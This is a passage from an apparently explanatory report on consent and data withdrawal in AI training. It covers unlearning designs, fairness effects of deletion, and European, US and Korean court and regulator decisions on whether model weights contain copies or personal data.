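Contributors also face some risk that their data could be extracted while their module is in use. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 maths documents and succeeded with 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the maths data. They recommend extra privacy protection during training for owners with sensitive data.

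*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes another design, which trains the model's weights only on public-domain and openly licensed text and keeps riskier text in a separate datastore. As the model writes, it searches the datastore for similar passages and uses the words that followed them to help predict the next word. Owners can withdraw their text by having it deleted from the datastore, which requires no retraining.

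Without the datastore, SILO performed about as well as Pythia, a model trained without such restrictions, on subjects the permitted text covered, but worse on others. Adding the datastore greatly narrowed the gap and sometimes reversed it, and a larger datastore helped more. The datastore contains the original text, so a leak would expose it directly. The design makes it easy to withdraw text later, but the first use is consensual only if the developer asks before adding the text.

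### What stays behind after withdrawal

Both designs work only for a model the developer still controls. Shi and colleagues have published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who has downloaded a module can keep using it after its owner withdraws. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, which is called distillation. Deleting a module from the older model doesn't change what the new model has already learned from it.

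Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that information can survive in the systems around a model as well as in the model itself. A chatbot may keep it in a search index, a cache of earlier answers or an agent's long-term memory, and later use it again. If another company holds a copy, its promise to delete it doesn't prove that it has done so. The training log that makes exact replay possible can also be a problem, because it keeps the deleted items' identifiers.

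### Whether deletion harms small groups more

If some groups withdraw their data more often than others, exact removal carries that consent bias into the model. In the earlier medicine example, consent filtering left 60 posts by patients and 720 by everyone else. Suppose a third of the patients' posts and 5% of the others are withdrawn after training. Patients would then have written 40 of the remaining 724 posts, and their share would fall from 7.7% to 5.5%. Exact removal would produce a model that fits this smaller share.

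Removing data may matter more for unusual people. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that models tend to memorise atypical examples, since little else in the data would lead to the same prediction. If one of a thousand similar posts is removed, the model can learn almost the same thing from the rest, but removing one of three may make it noticeably worse for people like the post's author who left their data in.

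Approximate removal can add errors. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) prove for a class of statistical models that the added error depends on how much data is removed and how much it differs from the rest. This suggests that the most distinctive groups of data would be the hardest to remove accurately. However, the proof covers much simpler models than chatbots, and the work is meant to correct bias rather than protect privacy.

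Experiments on image models show that making a model forget one group can shift errors to another. Haruna (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, made models forget a category such as young women. One method led a model to label a young woman's face as an older woman's, because that was the closest category left. With another method, fewer errors moved, but the model didn't fully forget the category and became worse at recognising the others. Forgetting a whole category is a harsher test than removing the data of only some of its members.

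Deletion doesn't always make a model less fair. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) found that SISA was fairer when some groups had more data deleted than others and the developer had divided the data into shards based on who was likely to withdraw. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) reports that a method designed to keep groups balanced produced fairer models than competing methods, even when it removed 90% of a group's data.

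*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that researchers underestimate the privacy risks of unlearning for minority groups. Researchers could separately test whether deletion also makes a chatbot less accurate for those groups by borrowing the design of *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023), which compares random deletions with deletions only from a minority and only from the majority. They would remove the same amount of text in each case and then measure the model's accuracy for each group. If the minority lost more accuracy when its own members withdrew, the members who had agreed to contribute would be left with a worse model.

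## Court and regulator decisions about trained models

If a developer won't remove a person's post from its model, that person can sue or complain to a regulator. The remedy a court or regulator can order may depend on whether the finished model still contains the post. American copyright law, for example, lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, but this applies to a model only if its weights count as a copy. More than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*). European courts reached different conclusions in their first rulings on whether a model's weights count as a copy.

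### Song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on the lyrics of nine songs in a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had brought against OpenAI. According to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. ChatGPT replied with recognisable but altered versions.

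OpenAI argued that its weights only reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. The court held that a copy doesn't need a separate, identifiable place in the model. An MP3 file counts as a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the sound, and some JPEG files scatter a picture's data throughout the file. The lyrics were in the weights in a comparable way, and anyone could get them out with a simple prompt. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail.

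The EU's text and data mining exception didn't protect OpenAI. The judges accepted that it covers copies a developer makes while assembling a corpus, since these prepare for analysis, but not copies inside the finished model, which serve no further analysis. GEMA had reserved its rights on its website and wrote to OpenAI about the reservation in December 2023. The court's reasoning about the weights would apply even if a rights holder had made no reservation, so for memorised works it effectively turns the opt-out rule into an opt-in one. The judges added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

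The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models or its answers, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages that the court has yet to set. The judges refused a grace period. OpenAI asked for a large security payment to cover the profits it would lose if it shut the models down for about 18 months until the appeal. The judges replied that OpenAI had said it could train a new model in six months, and that it could reasonably be expected to do so.

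The order names GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. It appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court and describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI might therefore be able to comply without changing the weights, by moving the models abroad and filtering their answers.

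### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about model weights. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the generated pictures after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts.

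The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by offering Stable Diffusion there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about images with its watermark. The model stayed available, and in December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

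The two courts also had different evidence. In Munich, the judges could compare the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers. In London, the copyright case no longer depended on whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular photograph. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find a copy in a model only if people can extract the work in a straightforward way. Both decisions fit that prediction. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

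If this approach were applied to the extraction experiments described earlier, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, though Meta trained it on both. Like *Sandman Slim*, the sister's post would probably fail the test. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying as policy.

Critics of the Munich ruling object to treating learned statistics as copies. The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that this blurs the distinction between a work and auxiliary material. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds some of the reasoning helpful and some unconvincing. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* examines whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive is a reproduction. The objection seems weaker when a one-line question retrieves the lyrics than it would for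 a work that takes millions of attempts to recover.

### Music that took 176 attempts

The same Munich judges applied their reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, GEMA's lawyers entered only the lyrics, a style and a title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court reasoned that if the resulting song had the original melody, the melody must have come from the model.

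Suno replied that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of its training data, but the judges pointed out that GEMA had claimed only that the weights held the six works at issue. The judges also rejected the argument that 176 attempts were too many. If a prompt produces a match once in 176 attempts, 10,000 people who enter it will get about 57 matches. Accepting that many attempts goes beyond what most people would call straightforward extraction, so the Munich approach is already broader than the one Lemley and Cooper predict.

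Another reason the text and data mining exception failed is that it requires lawful access, and Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the recordings. The court also applied American law, rejected Suno's fair use defence and prohibited it from reproducing the works for training in the United States. Nobody knows whether American courts would enforce that prohibition. The judgment is not final, and enforcement proceedings would have to decide whether the order covers versions of the model after v3.5 and v4.

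### Whether weights contain personal data

Data protection authorities, like courts, have disagreed about model weights, but they apply a different test. A model trained on a woman's writing about her brother can hold personal data about him without reproducing her sentences. It might give his name and diagnosis in words she never used.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and records relationships between them, and the authority considered these too abstract to count as information about a particular person. It concluded that people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model's weights. It also concluded that using a model isn't unlawful just because its developer trained it unlawfully.

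The European Data Protection Board rejected a general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Under the Opinion, such a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could obtain the personal data from it, either by extracting the data directly or by querying the model. Regulators must consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use, and developers must support a claim of anonymity with documents and test results.

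If a thread about a man's illness was in a model's training data, he could object to the model's answers about his illness under the Hamburg data protection authority's view, but he would have no claim over the weights. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, he might have one if the model isn't anonymous. The Opinion therefore gives developers a legal reason to reduce memorisation. Methods such as the Goldfish loss could help them argue that a model is anonymous, even if they trained it without a lawful basis.

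The EDPB also considered what happens when a developer trains a model unlawfully and someone then uses it.

| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still holds personal data, and the same company uses it | The regulator decides case by case; the missing lawful basis may make the later use unlawful too |
| The model still holds personal data, and another company uses it | The second company must make an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model, including any ruling against the developer |
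| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The earlier breach doesn't affect later use; the GDPR still applies to personal data that users enter |

In the second situation, if a regulator had already fined a developer for training its chatbot on carers' forums, a hospital buying the chatbot would have to look into the fine before using it. If no ruling exists and the developer keeps its sources secret, a much lighter check might be enough. The third situation is the most useful to developers because it separates the finished model from the way they obtained the data. The company could keep what it had learned without permission, although the brother would gain privacy.

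Regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. Where erasing only that data isn't possible, the EDPB accepts that regulators may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate.

### Public posts on Facebook and X

In spring 2025, Meta told European users that from 27 May it would train AI on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram unless they objected. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May.

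After a summary examination, the judges found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. They took into account that the posts were already public, that Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. The issue was harder for other people who appear in those posts. The judges considered that the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data would apply to these people's data only once they asked Meta to remove it, which they could do only if they knew about the post.

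The ruling settled only the emergency application, but Meta could start training as planned. In August 2025, the court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long. The German courts were deciding whether Meta could use the posts, so they didn't have to consider what should happen to a finished model.

The Irish regulator had more success in 2024 against X, which it took to court over the use of Europeans' public posts from 7 May to 1 August to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using those posts, at first temporarily and then permanently, but made no commitment to withdraw Grok. The regulator ended the case after X made the permanent commitment.

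### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no lawful basis for the training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April after adding clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, but it didn't have to retrain the model.

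In late 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a lawful basis, had not properly informed people, and had failed to report a data breach. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, as it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

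The changes OpenAI made in April 2023 have outlasted the fine. The regulator's temporary block led OpenAI to offer people an objection form within four weeks. The regulator took more than a year and a half to impose the fine, which a court then overturned.

### Opt-outs in front of judges

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, over one photograph. LAION had downloaded it to check whether its caption matched the picture, then listed the link and caption in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers have used to train image generators. The terms of the photo agency that displayed the picture prohibited automated downloads.

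Kneschke lost his case against LAION in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024. The court applied the scientific research exception, under which opt-outs don't count. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him in December 2025, also applying the general exception for text and data mining. It held that a ban written in ordinary language wasn't machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. Conventus Law lists a further appeal as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case concerns a downloaded file, so even a win for Kneschke wouldn't require anyone to change a model.

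The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule in its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and repeated them in answers. Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary of the article included a special 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned.

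Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles at issue. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that publishers can still opt out. Szpunar warns in the opinion that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

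Advocate General Szpunar was stricter about answers based on pages that the chatbot looks up. These can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that nobody needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly permit this use by making articles freely available. Rijo adds that the dolphin answer probably doesn't infringe. Advocates General only advise the court, and the judges have just begun their deliberations.

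If the judges follow him, developers will have a strong defence for training on articles that have no valid opt-out. OpenAI would be more affected by whether the defence also covers memorised text, because the Munich court accepted the exception for the corpus but refused it for the weights.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has repeatedly ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021, the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data it had taken from users without their express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

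In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children under 13 without parental permission. The following year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete customers' facial images and the models built from them, and not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

The FTC based these cases on deception, unfair practices or breaches of children's privacy law because the United States has no general federal rule requiring consent to AI training. The models served narrow purposes and were fairly easy to replace. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had released a new facial recognition model that did not use the app users' data before the settlement.

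In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on how likely they were to have too little money for a payment to Apple. Alipay had built the model using data on about 40 million people, which the payment company Kakao Pay had sent without their consent. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million).

In an earlier Korean case, Scatter Lab trained Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, on billions of private messages that people had uploaded to its relationship advice apps. Many of the messages came from these users' partners, who had never used the apps. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda in January 2021, within weeks of its launch, and promised to discard the model. The regulator fined the company 103 million won that April. Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda the next year with a new model.

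### The Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, American authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission. He also ruled that keeping millions of pirated copies as a permanent library was not fair use, and that part of the case was due to go to trial.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees and any split between author and publisher. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to change or delete any model, and it got no licence for future training. The authors kept the right to sue over what its models produce.

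The list of eligible books excluded many of the copies Anthropic had downloaded, largely because a work needed a timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office. Few people register forum posts, so even a settlement this large would have paid the sister nothing. The payment also penalized Anthropic for how it obtained the books. Under the same ruling, a company that bought and scanned them without asking their authors would have owed nothing.

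### Whether any major model has been withdrawn

No widely used general-purpose model appears to have been permanently withdrawn because people hadn't consented to the use of their data. Italy blocked ChatGPT but lifted the block after four weeks. Regulators have ordered the destruction of specialised models, and Iruda was a companion chatbot rather than a general-purpose model.

| Case | At stake | What happened to the model |
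|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Weights, answers and money | Appeal pending; GPT-4 had already left ChatGPT in Germany |
| GEMA v Suno | Training copies, weights, generated songs and money | Order covers two versions; not final |
| Getty v Stability AI | Weights, after Getty dropped two claims | Still available |
| Meta in Cologne | Use of posts in future training | Training went ahead |
| X in Ireland | Posts used in training | Grok stayed available |
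| Garante and OpenAI | Use of data, then money | Blocked in Italy for four weeks |
| Kneschke v LAION | One downloaded file | No model involved |
| Like Company v Google | Training and answers | Judgment pending |
| FTC orders | Files and weights; sometimes money | Companies had to destroy specialised models |
| Kakao Pay and Alipay | Weights and money | Alipay had to destroy the scoring model |
| Scatter Lab | Messages, weights and money | Company withdrew and replaced it |
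| Bartz v Anthropic | Files and money | Unchanged |

Long court cases favour developers because a company may have replaced a model several times before an appeal is heard. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and estimated in the Munich case that the appeal would be heard around May 2027, more than four years later. Courts also can't recall model weights that other people have already downloaded, such as those of Stable Diffusion.

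### What the remedies deter and restore

A fine deters a company financially only if the expected penalty is larger than the benefit of ignoring refusals. Suppose licensing a collection of refused text would cost €50 million, and a developer thinks a regulator has a one in ten chance of fining it for using the text anyway. The fine would have to exceed €500 million to make licensing cheaper. A €15 million fine would be enough only if the licences cost less than €1.5 million. Fines also go to the state, so the people whose data the company used get nothing from them.

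Settlements can pay authors, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was far larger than any fine in these cases, though it was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company that month. A payment of $3,100 may be fair compensation for an author who would have sold a licence, but one who would have refused at any price is paid without getting any say over the models.

Blocking outputs costs less and would protect the brother if the filter worked, but it does little for the sister if she objects to the training itself. In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, Bird & Bird expects developers to respond with a mixture of filters, licences and retraining. If filters alone satisfy the courts, developers will have little reason to leave out refused data when they train the next model.

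Destroying the model comes closest to giving the sister what she asked for, though it can't undo what the model has already revealed. It also probably deters companies most, because they lose the product as well as the data. The loss of the product also makes judges and regulators less likely to order destruction for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, especially if the complaint concerns a tiny part of its training data. People who gladly contributed their writing would lose the model too.

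Instead of ordering an immediate shutdown, a court could order a developer to leave the data out of its next model and block the relevant answers until then. The Munich judges' remark about six months of retraining suggests that such an order would be realistic. It would also cost developers far less than a shutdown, because they replace their main models often. But the court would need to see the training records to check that the developer had complied.
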